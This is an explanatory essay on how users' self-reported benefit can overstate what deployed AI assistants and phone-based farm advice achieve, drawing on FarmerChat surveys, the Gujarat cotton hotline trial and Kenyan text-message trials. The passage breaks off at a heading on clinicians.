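# Why user-reported benefit can mislead evaluations of deployed AI assistants

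## What users report and what an evaluation needs to know

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language, now usually using a large language model. Companies, charities and governments offer such assistants to farmers, patients, students and office workers. An obvious way to find out whether an assistant helps is to ask its users. Their answers are a *reported benefit*, which is what users say a tool did for them, including their satisfaction, the gains they perceive and the advice they say they followed. A *measured outcome* is a result that someone records without relying on the user's opinion of the tool, such as a weighed harvest, a laboratory test or earnings in a register. The two sometimes agree, but in some field trials that recorded both, they differed widely.

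Much of the evidence comes from *agricultural extension*, which means services that give farmers advice on growing and selling, in person or by phone. Governments have long paid for these services. One reason, according to *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004), is that the knowledge has the character of a public good. What one farmer pays to learn soon reaches the neighbours, so private sellers supply too little of it. According to the Innovation Commission's *Late Stage Innovation*, farmers often outnumber extension agents by more than 1,000 to 1, and only 6% of farmers in one set of Indian surveys had received advice from an agent in the previous year. This shortage of human advisers explains the interest in chatbots. Farm advice is also attractive to evaluators because they can measure harvests without relying on the farmer's opinion of the adviser.

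FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is one of the largest of these chatbots. A farmer asks a question by text, voice or photograph, the system looks up relevant passages in a library of vetted agricultural documents, and a language model turns them into a reply in the farmer's language (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024, *Farmer.Chat*). The chatbot had about 15,000 users when that paper was written. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, gives a figure of around 1.6 million farmers in six countries.

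### Seventy per cent

60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) is based on phone interviews with 450 of those users. 60 Decibels, a research firm that surveys the customers of companies and charities, drew names at random from a list of 7,131 Kenyan contacts who had used FarmerChat at least once since January 2025, and held the interviews in July and August. Seventy per cent said they had applied some of its advice on their farm in the previous 30 days. Even more, 96%, said their way of farming had improved because of FarmerChat, and 78% said the advice had given them a "much better" season.

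Other publications have since repeated the 70% figure. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* lists it among results that "show that this approach is working". Devex's *AI for agriculture*, citing internal and outside surveys, says approximately 70% of active monthly users apply the advice, "leading to tangible livelihood improvements". This omits the word "reported" and adds an effect on livelihoods, which 60 Decibels did not measure. The Center for Global Development article is more careful, describing the survey as a signal that gave Digital Green the confidence to pay for a proper trial, but "no substitute" for one.

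60 Decibels went some way towards testing this figure. Digital Green gave it the last three questions each user had put to FarmerChat, together with the replies. The interviewers saw only the questions. They reminded farmers of a question and asked whether they remembered it and what they had done as a result. Nearly everyone (96%) remembered at least one question, and about two thirds of those who did named something they had done. Analysts then compared these accounts with FarmerChat's replies. They found a full or partial match for 49% of the whole sample, and a full match for about a quarter.

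Some of the drop from 70% to 49% comes from the narrower second question, which covered only three queries, while the first covered everything the farmer had ever asked. Even so, the exercise goes further than most satisfaction surveys, and it makes the 70% hard to dismiss as politeness. One farmer, who had asked for a natural remedy for a cow's ear trouble, mentioned without being prompted that they had mixed garlic with an oil, as FarmerChat had recommended. That farmer had very probably read the reply and acted on it.

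Other matches between reply and action are weaker evidence that the reply had an effect. A farmer who had asked about moisture levels for drying grain reported drying the produce and checking it with "the gadget I use to measure". This sounds like someone who already owned a moisture meter and would have dried the grain anyway, so the reply may have changed nothing.

The phone survey was also subject to selection, since its response rate was only 19%. Just over half of the respondents had attended a university or polytechnic, and 60 Decibels concludes that FarmerChat is not reaching the least literate farmers. The discussion of attrition covers bounds on how far the missing answers could move the 70%. Selection was stronger in the user studies that Singh and colleagues ran in 2024. They chose participants for active engagement, in one study people who sent at least two queries a week, and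 drew on those participants' reports when describing FarmerChat as effective in improving farming practices.

60 Decibels compared FarmerChat's results with a benchmark drawn from customers of 48 farm-advice companies in East Africa. Among FarmerChat's users, 68% say their way of farming has "very much improved", compared with 42% of the benchmark group. This is useful for a donor choosing between two services that farmers like, but it doesn't show how farmers fare without any service, because both groups consist entirely of customers.

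### What would have happened anyway

One of the farmers 60 Decibels interviewed, a man of 32, harvested one sack of beans before he found FarmerChat and two sacks last season, after manuring the soil and checking its acidity before applying fertiliser. He credits the advice and may be right, but last season may also have brought better rain or fewer pests, or he may have planted more beans. The effect of FarmerChat on his harvest is the difference between what he harvested and what he would have harvested from the same field in the same season without the app. Evaluators call what would have happened to the same person without the tool the *counterfactual*, and nobody can observe it. His harvest from the year before is a poor substitute wherever the weather matters.

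A better stand-in is the harvest of other farmers in the same season. The difficulty is to find farmers who resemble the users in everything except the tool. People who install a farming app and keep using it are likely to differ from their neighbours in schooling, in money, in owning a smartphone, and in how much they care about farming in the first place. An evaluator can match users with non-users on whatever the data contain, but as J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* points out, one must then assume that the two groups were also alike in ways nobody can measure, and there is no means of testing that assumption. (J-PAL is a research network that has run more than 1,100 randomised trials of social programmes.)

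A *randomised trial* avoids this difficulty by offering the tool at random. In the simplest form, researchers have a computer randomly pick half the people or villages on a list. They offer the tool to that half and withhold it from the rest, who form the *control group*. Later they measure the same outcome in both groups, as Abate and colleagues plan to do in a trial now running in 600 Kenyan villages, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025). Because the selection is random, the two groups have a similar mix of keen and indifferent farmers, and of rich and poor ones, and rain affects both groups. Any difference at harvest comes from either the offer of the tool or chance, and researchers can use statistical methods to estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

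J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* has an example of what goes wrong without random assignment. Researchers in Indonesia randomly assigned villages to test whether identity cards would help poor households obtain the subsidised rice they were entitled to. Had local officials decided where the cards went, those who ran a corrupt or sloppy distribution might have kept them out, while villages where the rice already arrived would have taken them. Comparing villages with and without cards would then have made the cards look more effective than they were, because the villages with cards already had more honest officials.

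Evaluators also need to consider what the control group receives. People without an AI assistant can usually turn to something else, such as a radio programme, a neighbour, a search engine or an extension agent who comes twice a year. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) asks evaluators to settle which of these the tool has to beat. A farmer may truthfully say that FarmerChat gave good advice, even though the fertiliser shop could have given the same advice.

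Some people who are offered a tool never use it. Researchers therefore usually report the *intention-to-treat effect* as a trial's main result. This is the average difference between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Non-users are included because chance decided who got the offer but not who took it up. If the researchers dropped the non-users from the group offered the app, they could not drop the corresponding people from the control group, since nobody knows which of them would have ignored it. They would again be comparing keen farmers with a mixture of keen and less keen ones. The intention-to-treat effect is also the number a ministry wants when it considers paying for an offer to a million farmers, many of whom will not take it up.

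### From use to income

There are several steps between opening an app and being better off, and an evaluation can stop at any of them. In 1975 Claude Bennett drew up a hierarchy of evidence for extension programmes. It starts with the resources a programme spends, followed by its activities, the people who take part, their reactions, changes in what they know, think or can do, changes in practice, and finally end results such as higher profits or better health. A simpler version fits an AI assistant, and the FarmerChat survey can be mapped onto it.

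| Step | What it means for a farmer | What 60 Decibels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Asks a question | Everyone on the list had used FarmerChat since January 2025 |
| Satisfaction | Likes the answer | Net promoter score of 63 |
| Knowledge | Learns something true and new | 61% said that most or all of the advice was new to them |
| Changed behaviour | Does something differently | 70% said they had applied advice; 49% described an action that matched it |
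| Output | Gets more maize or milk | 78% said the season was "much better"; no weighed harvests |
| Income or well-being | Has more money after costs, eats better, worries less | No earnings records |

(A *net promoter score* is the share of people who give 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product, minus the share who give 6 or less.)

Each step can fail while the one before it succeeds. A farmer can enjoy an answer and learn nothing from it, or learn something and lack the money to act. The second problem appears to be common. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five AI advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including FarmerChat. In a survey of more than 800 users, the average net promoter score was 60, well above 60 Decibels' benchmarks for digital farm services.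 Yet half of the users who had not applied the advice said they could not get or afford the inputs. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues call the survey encouraging and name rigorous evaluation of yields and livelihoods as the next step.

The last link, from output to income, is easy to forget. A dairy farmer in the FarmerChat survey asked how many meals a day a cow should have. Afterwards the farmer raised the feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day and added young maize plants, and milk production went from 18 to 22 litres. That is 22% more milk for 40% more feed. Whether this raised the farmer's income depends on the prices of feed and milk, which 60 Decibels doesn't give. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to FarmerChat, since the reply that 60 Decibels prints recommends two or three balanced meals a day and doesn't mention a larger ration.

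Users are in a good position to judge the early steps. The farmer knows best whether a reply was too long or used words he did not understand, and a developer can act on such complaints the same week. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* accordingly advises funders not to demand impact evaluations of early-stage products. Users have less evidence about the later steps. To say that a season was better *because of* the advice, a farmer has to estimate what he would have harvested without it.

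Evaluators seldom measure end results. *Evidence of Impact* (2012), a review of the *Journal of Extension* over five periods between 1965 and 2009, sorted 302 evaluations of American extension programmes by the highest of Bennett's levels each documented. About a quarter stopped at participants' reactions, 30% at what participants had learned or felt, and 27% at changed practice. Seventeen of the 302, or 5.6%, documented end results, and the share was still under 7% in the last period. Income is slow and expensive to measure, and many things besides advice affect it, so evaluators understandably settle for what a questionnaire can measure. The Center for Global Development playbook warns that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning, and that no single measure of engagement or behaviour reliably predicts the final outcome.

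### An accounting of reported benefit

Suppose an interviewer asks a user how much a tool raised his harvest, and he names a figure. It helps to write that figure as a sum:

reported benefit = true gain + counterfactual error + demand + novelty

The *true gain* is the difference between what the user harvests once he is used to the tool and what he would have harvested without it. The *counterfactual error* is the amount by which he misjudges what he would have harvested without it. If the bean farmer believes he would have harvested one sack, but good rains would have given him one and a half, he overstates the tool's benefit by half a sack. *Demand* is short for the *experimenter demand effect*, a change in answers or behaviour caused by the participant's belief about what the researcher wants. A farmer who thinks the caller supports the app may round his answer up. *Novelty* is the part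 of the response that occurs because the tool is new and will fade with use. The farmer may give a more favourable answer at first, or take extra care in the field during the first season that he will not keep up.

Any of the last three terms can be negative. A user whose crop failed in a drought may blame the tool, and a proud user may claim he already knew everything it told him. The algebra alone therefore gives no reason to expect reported benefit to be too high. That requires evidence about each term, and the size of the terms will differ from one tool to another.

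The evaluator then averages the reports, but the average covers only people who answer. People who tried the tool once and deleted it are usually missing from the list of active users or do not respond. If they gained less than the people who kept using it, the average is too high even when every report is accurate.

An invented example shows how the pieces add up. A charity offers a farm-advice tool to 1,000 people. Every figure below is a percentage of the average harvest without the tool.

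- 400 people keep using it and gain 5%.
- 600 people give it up and gain nothing.
- The average gain over all 1,000 is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2%.

At the end of the first season, the charity phones the 400 who are still using the tool and asks how much it has helped. They overestimate its contribution by 6 points because they credit it with some of the effect of the good weather. They add 4 points to please the caller and 3 more out of early enthusiasm. The average answer is 5 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 18%.

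So the charity hears of an 18% gain, when the average for everyone offered the tool is 2%. Of the 16 points in between, 13 come from errors in the answers and 3 from asking only the people who stayed. Training the interviewers better might remove some of the 13 points, but it would not reduce the 3, because even if the people who stayed answered with perfect accuracy, they would report 5%, two and a half times the average for everyone offered the tool.

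The 2% and the 5% are both true, but they suit different decisions. A funder who wants to know what another 1,000 offers will achieve should use the 2%, which is the intention-to-treat effect the charity would have estimated if it had run a trial with a control group. A farmer who is sure to persist may care more about the 5%. An evaluator could also estimate that number from a trial by dividing the 2% by the share who used the tool (2 ÷ 0.4 = 5), provided that those who gave up neither gained nor lost anything.

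A measured outcome can mislead about as badly as an opinion if there is no sound comparison group. Instead of running a trial, the charity could weigh the stayers' crops and compare them with those of ordinary farmers in the district. This would remove the errors in the answers, but the stayers may be better farmers to begin with. Suppose the 400 stayers would have harvested 110 without the tool, where the average farmer harvests 100, and they harvest 115 with it. Even if every crop was weighed accurately, the charity would attribute a 15% gain to the tool, when itraised the stayers' harvest by less than 5%.

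### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error. *Random error* scatters answers around the truth, some too high and some too low. One farmer remembers two sacks as three, and another remembers three as two. Over many people these mistakes tend to offset each other, and the scatter of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If individual reports have a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely values spread around their average) of 20 points, the average of 400 reports will typically miss by about 20 ÷ √400 = 1 point, and the average of 1,600 by half a point. *Bias* is error that tends to go in one direction. In the invented example, the 13 points of overstatement are bias, and would still be 13 points if the charity phoned 400,000 people.

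60 Decibels gives its FarmerChat results a margin of error of about 4%, which covers only random sampling error. With 4,500 interviews instead of 450, the margin for the 70% figure would fall to a little over 1 point, but the answers could still be too generous and could still leave out four people in five. A narrow margin around a biased average may even do harm by leading readers to trust the average more than they should.

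Some biases do cancel in a randomised trial, which is one reason why trials can often make do with imperfect measures. Say that all farmers, users or not, overstate their harvest by 10 when a stranger asks. In a trial where the tool truly raises the average harvest from 100 to 102, the group with the offer will report 112 and the control group 110. The difference is 2, which is correct. Neither group told the truth, and the comparison came out right because both were wrong by the same amount. In symbols, if *b* is the average bias in each group,

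reported difference = true effect + (*b* in the offered group − *b* in the control group)

and the bracket is zero when the two biases are equal. A survey of users alone has no second group to subtract, so the whole of *b* stays in the answer.

Equal bias is a strong condition, however, and knowledge of the tool can break it. Farmers who have used an app for a season may feel obliged to give its makers good news, while farmers who never received it have no such obligation. If only the offered group overstates its harvest by 10, the reports are 112 and 100, and the estimated effect is 12 when the true effect is 2. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, but it does not ensure that they report in the same way once only one of them has had the tool.

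The wording of the question also matters. Researchers can ask both groups "How many sacks did you harvest?" and compare the answers. But "Did FarmerChat improve your season?" makes sense only to people who have FarmerChat, so even a well-randomized trial has no control-group answer to subtract.

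## Satisfaction, adoption, yield and income in trials of phone-based farm advice

Randomised trials of farm advice by phone began well before chatbots, when agronomists answered the questions themselves. Researchers could ask farmers with and without the service the same questions about their farms. One of the fullest accounts is *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020), which followed cotton farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat for two years and reported results ranging from their first calls to their profits.

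### A cotton hotline in Gujarat

Avaaj Otalo was a hotline that worked on basic phones. A farmer called a toll-free number, used the keypad to navigate a menu and recorded a question. An agronomist from the Development Support Centre, a local non-profit, replied with a recorded message that other callers could hear. One farmer asked what to spray on curling cotton leaves and got the names and doses of two pesticides. The service also called farmers about once a week with an automated message on weather, pests or crop care.

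Cole and Fernando picked 30 cotton-growing households at random in each of 40 villages and used scratch cards to divide them into three groups of 400. The first group received free access to the hotline. The second received the same access plus a yearly training session of about two and a half hours, in case farmers would not trust a purely digital service. The third was the control group. Interviewers surveyed the farmers before the service began in 2011, after one year and after two years. About a tenth of the farmers with access and a tenth of the control group were missing from the last survey. The training session rarely changed the results, so Cole and Fernando mostly report the 800 farmers with access as one group.

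| Step | Farmers with access, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Use | Nearly 90% called within two years; the average farmer made 22 calls and listened for seven hours |
| Trust in advice by phone | 5.9 points higher on a ten-point scale |
| Source of advice | 66 percentage points more said they used information from phones |
| Knowledge | 0.35 more correct answers in a quiz of 44 questions, which could be chance |
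| Changed practice | Index of recommended cotton inputs 0.125 standard deviations higher |
| Spending on inputs | 8% higher, mostly because of irrigation and seed |
| Yield | Cotton 3 kilograms an acre higher, or 0.5%, which could be chance |
| Profit | 1.4% higher, which could be chance |

The hotline's effects are far smaller from the fourth row on than in the first three. An evaluator who saw only the first three rows would have called the hotline a great success, because hardly anyone in these villages trusted advice by phone before the trial and most farmers with access did two years later. But access added less than half a correct answer on the quiz, even though there was plenty left to learn, since farmers in the control group had answered 32% of the questions correctly at the start.

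The most active 10% of users accounted for 70% of the time spent on incoming calls. Use declined after the first six months, apart from peaks at sowing and harvest. Cole and Fernando suggest that farmers had learned enough by then to need only occasional updates, but the quiz results give little support to that explanation.

Cole and Fernando measured changed practice with an index. An agronomist marked whether each practice in the survey was in line with good advice, and the index combined those marks. Its rise of 0.125 standard deviations reflects changes such as a 6 percentage point increase in the share of farmers planting a recommended cotton seed, from 42%. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*, a summary for policymakers, says that farmers with the service were 12.5% more likely to adopt recommended technologies. That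 figure seems to be the 0.125 standard deviations misread as a percentage.

A weakness of the design is that farmers with and without access lived in the same villages and could talk to each other. Only 29 farmers in the control group ever called the hotline, but others may have heard its advice second-hand, which would make the service look less useful than it was. Before the trial, Cole and Fernando asked farmers whom they discussed farming with, and they adjusted for how many of those contacts had access. The estimates rose slightly, but not enough to change the overall conclusions.

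At the end of the trial, the researchers also offered to sell farmers a nine-month subscription. Most farmers took part in a bidding exercise in which each stated the highest price he would pay, and the researchers then drew a price at random. If the drawn price was no higher than his bid, he bought the subscription at that price. A farmer who bid too high out of politeness risked paying more than he thought the service was worth, so the bids are better evidence of what farmers thought of it than ratings would be.

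Farmers in the control group bid 72 rupees on average, a little over a dollar. Farmers who had used the hotline for two years bid about 18 rupees more, an increase of a quarter, which is much smaller than the change in trust. The average bid across all participants, including some farmers from outside the trial, was just under $2, while the service cost about $7 to run for the same period. The bids do not prove whether the advice was useful. A farmer may bid low because he is short of cash or expects to hear the advice from a neighbour, and even a farmer who bids high has to guess whether it raised his income.

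### Checks on the farmers' answers

Apart from the call logs, nearly everything in the table, including harvests, comes from what farmers told an interviewer. A farmer can report how much cotton he picked without judging the hotline, so his answer still counts as a measured outcome, but he may misremember or round the amount. Answers about trust and sources of advice are more susceptible to politeness, and Cole and Fernando took three precautions against it.

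First, the interviewers did not work for the hotline or the non-profit behind it, and did not present themselves as connected with the service. Second, Cole and Fernando compared farmers' answers with the server's record of calls. The record showed that 53.5% of farmers had called in with a question, while 55.5% of farmers said they had. Third, they asked about a topic that the hotline did not cover. Farmers named, without prompting, their most important source of information for each kind of decision. Those with access to the hotline were 29 percentage points more likely than the control group to name phones for weather and 17 points more likely for pests. For crop prices, which Avaaj Otalo never provided, the difference was 0.2 points. If farmers had named phones just to please the interviewer, they would probably have named them for prices too.

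These checks make wholesale flattery unlikely, but they mostly concern the early steps, such as whether a farmer rang the number, which is easy to remember and gives little reason to lie. The comparison with the server also covers only the first months, because it comes from an early draft of the paper, Cole and Fernando (2012), *The Value of Advice*. Cole and Fernando concede that farmers who knew what the hotline offered could still have exaggerated how useful those features were.

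When researchers compare two groups on dozens of outcomes, some will differ by chance. A standard correction estimates how often chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one in question anywhere in the set. An appendix to the accepted manuscript, *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020), reports this as roughly 35% of the time for changed inputs, 39% for knowledge and 94% for yields. Among the separate outcomes, only the shift in where farmers said they got their information remains statistically significant after the correction. The hotline's best-supported effect is therefore also one of those that depend most on what farmers chose to tell the interviewer.

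### What became of the 28% gain

Earlier drafts gave a more favourable account of the hotline. The 2012 draft drew on phone interviews with 798 farmers during the first months and had no yields to report. It reported that farmers with access were buying a more effective pesticide and sowing more cumin, a valuable but risky crop. *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2016), which used all the surveys, reported that advice had raised yields by 28% in cumin and by 8.6% in cotton, the latter "for a sub-group receiving reminders". The published paper, on the same trial and the same farmers, reports no systematic gain in yield or profit.

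Some of the early findings had already gone by 2016. Cole and Fernando then explained the pesticide result as a difference that had existed before the hotline opened, and found no effect on cumin planting among the farmers in the trial. (The pesticide result came back in the published paper, by a different method and at about 6 percentage points instead of 10.)

In the 2016 draft, the 8.6% yield figure was for the 500 farmers who received regular calls reminding them to use the hotline, and only in the first year. The 28% figure was for all cumin growers with access, and only in the second year. Cole and Fernando nevertheless combined the two to calculate the return on the service, treating the better year for each crop as typical. By their calculation, a household earned about $200 more from cotton and $65 more from cumin, and spent $50 more on inputs. This left a profit of $215 on two years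 of a service that cost $20, or more than $10 for each dollar spent.

Farmers' bids might have raised some doubt about the estimated profit of $215 over two years. That is about $80 in nine months, but farmers bid less than $2 for nine months of the service. Cole and Fernando took the difference as an argument for a subsidy, since farmers were apparently failing to buy something very profitable. It could also have meant that the profit was smaller than estimated.

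The published paper combines both years, groups farmers who got reminders with the others, and uses a different statistical method from the 2016 draft. The draft used *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in yield since before the trial among farmers with access and subtracts the change in the control group. The published paper uses *ANCOVA*, which compares the later yields directly and adjusts for a farmer's earlier yield only as far as it predicts the later one. ANCOVA is more precise when one year's yield poorly predicts the next, because subtracting the earlier yield then adds noise. The results by both methods, taken from the appendix, appear below in kilograms per acre, with the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) in brackets.

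| Crop and method | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, old method | +39 (34) | +30 (34) | +35 (31) |
| Cotton, new method | +13 (20) | −4 (20) | +3 (14) |
| Cumin, old method | −8 (24) | +51 (23) | +18 (21) |
| Cumin, new method | −38 (20) | +48 (23) | +2 (15) |

With the new method, the large gain in cumin remains in the second year, at 48 kilograms on a pre-trial average of 173. But the new method also shows a loss of 38 kilograms in the first year, which nearly cancels the gain. Weather may explain part of the swing, since advice that suits a wet season can be wrong for a dry one. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the new method compares only 218 cumin growers in the first year and 174 in the second, and yields vary greatly from farm to farm.

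Even by the old method, combining the two years removes the evidence of a gain in cumin. The estimated gain is 18 kilograms with a standard error of 21, which is compatible with no gain. The same is true of cotton, where farmers with reminders gained an estimated 15 kilograms an acre over both years, or about 2%, with a standard error of 16.

Measuring the yields of three crops in two years gives six tests. If the hotline had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, at least one would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can guard against this with a *pre-analysis plan*, which states in advance which comparisons will count. Cole and Fernando did not write one, partly because they could not know what farmers would ask the hotline about. They deserve credit for later reporting the weaker result, since Cole had co-founded a non-profit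 in 2015 to expand such services.

The published paper's results are still consistent with a small benefit. Its standard errors imply a range of roughly −3.5% to +4.4% for the effect on cotton yields and −3.7% to +6.5% for profit. Cole and Fernando cite a review of six studies of digital farm advice in India and Africa, which found an average yield gain of about 4%. They calculate that a gain of that size would earn a farmer $77 after the cost of the extra inputs. Their trial cannot distinguish this outcome from one in which farmers spent 8% more on inputs and got no return.

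### Text messages and purchase records

A trial can avoid relying on farmers' word by recording what they buy. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, did this in six trials of text messages with more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. A Kenyan public research agency ran one of the programmes, the non-profits Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells seed and fertiliser on credit, ran the other three.

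All six programmes encouraged maize farmers to try agricultural lime, a cheap material that reduces soil acidity. Only about a third of farmers who did not receive the messages could name lime as a remedy for acidity. Four of the programmes also recommended particular fertilisers.

One Acre Fund could look up each farmer's orders in its own records. In the other three trials, farmers received discount coupons whether or not they got the messages, and local shops recorded who redeemed them. Farmers could exchange one of the coupons for either 10 kilograms of lime or a bar of soap, so even those without cash could show whether they wanted lime.

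Fabregas and colleagues combined all six trials and found that the messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). The odds are the number of farmers who follow the advice divided by the number who do not. If 10 farmers in 100 would have bought lime anyway, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 0.136, which corresponds to about 12 farmers in 100, an increase of about 2 percentage points. The average effect across the trials, measured directly in percentage points, was also about 2.

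This effect is small enough that a single trial of ordinary size could easily miss it. For lime alone, the odds ratio ranged from 0.87 in the smallest trial, which had 773 farmers, to 1.38 in one of the One Acre Fund trials. The range of uncertainty for the smallest trial was 0.53 to 1.42, and Fabregas and colleagues could not reject the possibility that all six programmes had the same effect in terms of odds. The difference between the two results therefore does not establish that one programme worked and the other failed.

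The messages increased knowledge about lime more than purchases of it. In the four trials with a survey at the end, the share of farmers who knew what lime was for rose by 8 percentage points, four times the average effect on purchases. The effect on purchases faded after one season among farmers who received no further messages. Their odds of buying lime were just 1.06 times those of the control group, a difference that could be chance. Farmers who received messages again kept buying more. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that the messages worked partly by reminding farmers about lime at the time of purchase. More detailed messages, with information about local soils, did no better than simple ones, and adding a phone call from a field officer did not increase the effect. This is a reason for caution about any service whose main attraction is tailored advice, though a text message leaves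 little room for tailoring.

The four surveys also allowed a comparison of farmers' answers with purchase records from the shops and One Acre Fund. For lime, the effect of the messages was larger in the survey answers than in the records. Either farmers who had received the messages were more inclined to say they had used lime when they had not, or the records missed more of their purchases. A general tendency to claim good habits would not explain the difference, because it would raise the answers equally among farmers who did and did not receive the messages.

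The second explanation is possible, because farmers could have bought lime from a shop outside the scheme. In one of the trials, however, farmers whose answers did not match the records were less able to name the shop where they said they had bought the lime, and more likely to name one that had not stocked any at the time. This suggests false or mistaken reports, although Fabregas and colleagues do not claim that misreporting accounts for the whole gap.

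Part of the difference may come from timing. In the trial with the public research agency, the survey covered the season in which the messages went out, while the coupons recorded purchases for the following season. If the effect was already fading, the survey would show a larger effect than the coupons even if farmers answered honestly.

For fertiliser, the effects in the surveys and in the records did not differ significantly, and for lime the discrepancy appeared in only some trials. Most of these farmers already used some fertiliser, whereas lime was new to them and they received repeated messages recommending it. That might explain why they exaggerated their use of lime but not fertiliser, though this is only a guess. An evaluator who wanted to correct the answers by a fixed percentage would have no basis for choosing one. It would be safer to check a subsample of the answers in each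 new trial.

In the three trials with coupons, the purchase records show only what farmers chose when the inputs were discounted or free, and in any of the trials farmers could have acquired lime without using it. Fabregas and colleagues also had no data on harvests. They estimate that a large programme would return $46 for each dollar by combining the purchases with yields from agronomic trials, so the estimate depends on ordinary farmers getting similar results from lime. Still, a text message in Kenya could cost less than a third of a cent, so the programme could be well worth its cost even if the true benefit were several times smaller.

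Other trials of text messages have had mixed results. Fafchamps and Minten (2012) tested a service in India that sent weather forecasts, prices and crop advice, and found no effect on how farmers cultivated their land. In Kenya, Casaburi and colleagues ran two trials of messages from an agribusiness to sugar-cane growers. The messages raised yields in the first trial but had no statistically significant effect in the second. As the lime trials show, the same modest effect can easily produce a significant result in one trial and an insignificant result in another.

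### Why effects shrink on the way to profit

Even good advice changes the average harvest only through the farmers who act on it. In experiments in Kenya, small doses of lime raised maize yields by up to 14%. If messages persuade 2 more farmers in 100 to use lime, and each gains the full 14%, the average yield rises by 0.02 × 14% = 0.28%. The average gain is small, even though the advice is correct, because the other 98 farmers do what they would have done anyway.

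An evaluator then has to detect that 0.28% despite everything else that makes harvests differ. In Gujarat, cotton yields averaged 695 kilograms an acre before the trial, with a standard deviation of 469, or 67% of the average. Soil, rain, pests, skill and errors of memory contribute to this spread. They make the comparison between randomly chosen groups less precise but don't bias it. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many farmers.

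Yield is the harvest divided by the area of the field, so a mistake in either makes it wrong. If a farmer harvests 700 kilograms from one acre but believes his field measures 1.2 acres, his yield will appear to be 583 kilograms per acre. Calculating profit introduces further errors, from prices and every item of spending, and requires the evaluator to put a price on the family's unpaid labour.

The gain itself usually shrinks as well, because following advice costs money. Suppose the hotline in Gujarat had raised crop revenue by 4%. The average farmer took in about 161,000 rupees before the trial, so 4% would be roughly 6,400 rupees. The extra inputs cost about 1,800, leaving 4,600. The standard deviation of profit was 126,000 rupees, so the farmer's profit would rise by less than 0.04 standard deviations, whereas a 4% gain in cotton yield would be about 0.06 standard deviations of yield.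 The effect on trust in the same trial was nearly three standard deviations.

This difference in precision makes it tempting to report the early steps, which respond strongly and quickly and can be measured with a few hundred farmers. The later steps may show no detectable change after two years even if the service is worth paying for, so a null result for profit in a small trial is weak evidence against a cheap service. Nor does a large effect on trust provide strong evidence for the service, because trust can rise without any increase in cotton yield.

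### Checking reported harvests with crop cuts and satellites

A cheap service can be worth running even if it raises yields by only 1 or 2%. According to Cole and Fernando, by 2020 a non-profit that Cole had co-founded was running a service similar to Avaaj Otalo for almost 600,000 farmers in the eastern Indian state of Odisha, at a cost of about $2 a year each. A trial needs many thousands of farmers to detect a gain of 1 or 2%, and even slight errors in their reports could hide the gain or create a false one.

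The difference between these two invented figures comes from plot area. Harvest is yield multiplied by area, and 1.04 ÷ 1.02 is about 1.02, so the farmers with access reported about 2% more land under the crop. If they did plant more, the harvest figure includes a benefit that the yield figure leaves out. If they only overstated the size of their plots, their true yields rose by 4%, not 2%. An evaluator who records only the yield cannot tell which happened.

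Farmers may also overstate their harvests. One way to check without asking them is a *crop cut*, in which a field team marks out part of a field, harvests it and weighs the crop. A crop cut does not depend on the farmer's memory or politeness, but the marked patch may be better or worse than the rest of the field, and a careful team may gather grain that the farmer would have lost. Fabregas and colleagues add that crop cuts can be too expensive at the sample sizes needed to detect small effects.

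The other way is to predict yields from satellite images. Satellites record the light a field reflects, which changes as the crop grows. A statistical model fitted to fields with known yields then turns those readings into a prediction. The big advantage is that a satellite can cover a field whether or not its owner answers the survey.

This lets researchers test for bias from *attrition*, the loss of participants or their data before the end of a trial. If farmers with access to the advice tended to avoid the interviewer after a poor harvest, the remaining farmers with access would look better than the control group even if the advice had done nothing. Researchers can use the predicted yields of the farmers who did not answer to check whether those farmers differ between the two groups. They can test for biased reporting in a similar way. If farmers with access exaggerate more than the control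 group, their reported yields should exceed the predicted ones by a wider margin.

When surveys and satellites disagree, the surveys may still be right. If predicted yields showed a benefit in the first year of a trial but not the second, the benefit might have faded, as the effect of the text messages on purchases did. But satellite predictions also have faults that could hide a gain of 1 or 2%. Clouds block the view during the rainy season, and on small plots a single pixel can include part of a neighbour's field. Predictions also tend towards the average, which makes good and bad harvests look more alike than they are. And because the model predicts yield per unit of land, it would miss any extra harvest from planting a larger area.

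## Advice that professionals like and outcomes for the people they serve

Clinicians' satisfaction with an AI assistant is, at best, indirect evidence of whether it helps patients. When a nurse or doctor follows bad advice, the patient bears most of the consequences. Clinicians can say whether an assistant is quick, clear and easy to use, but many never see the patient again and so do not learn whether its advice worked. Most people with a cough or a mild fever recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so poor advice can appear to work. Clinicians may also value an assistant for its effect on their own work, for instance because it gives them confidence or reminds them to complete a record.

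### Two care plans for every patient

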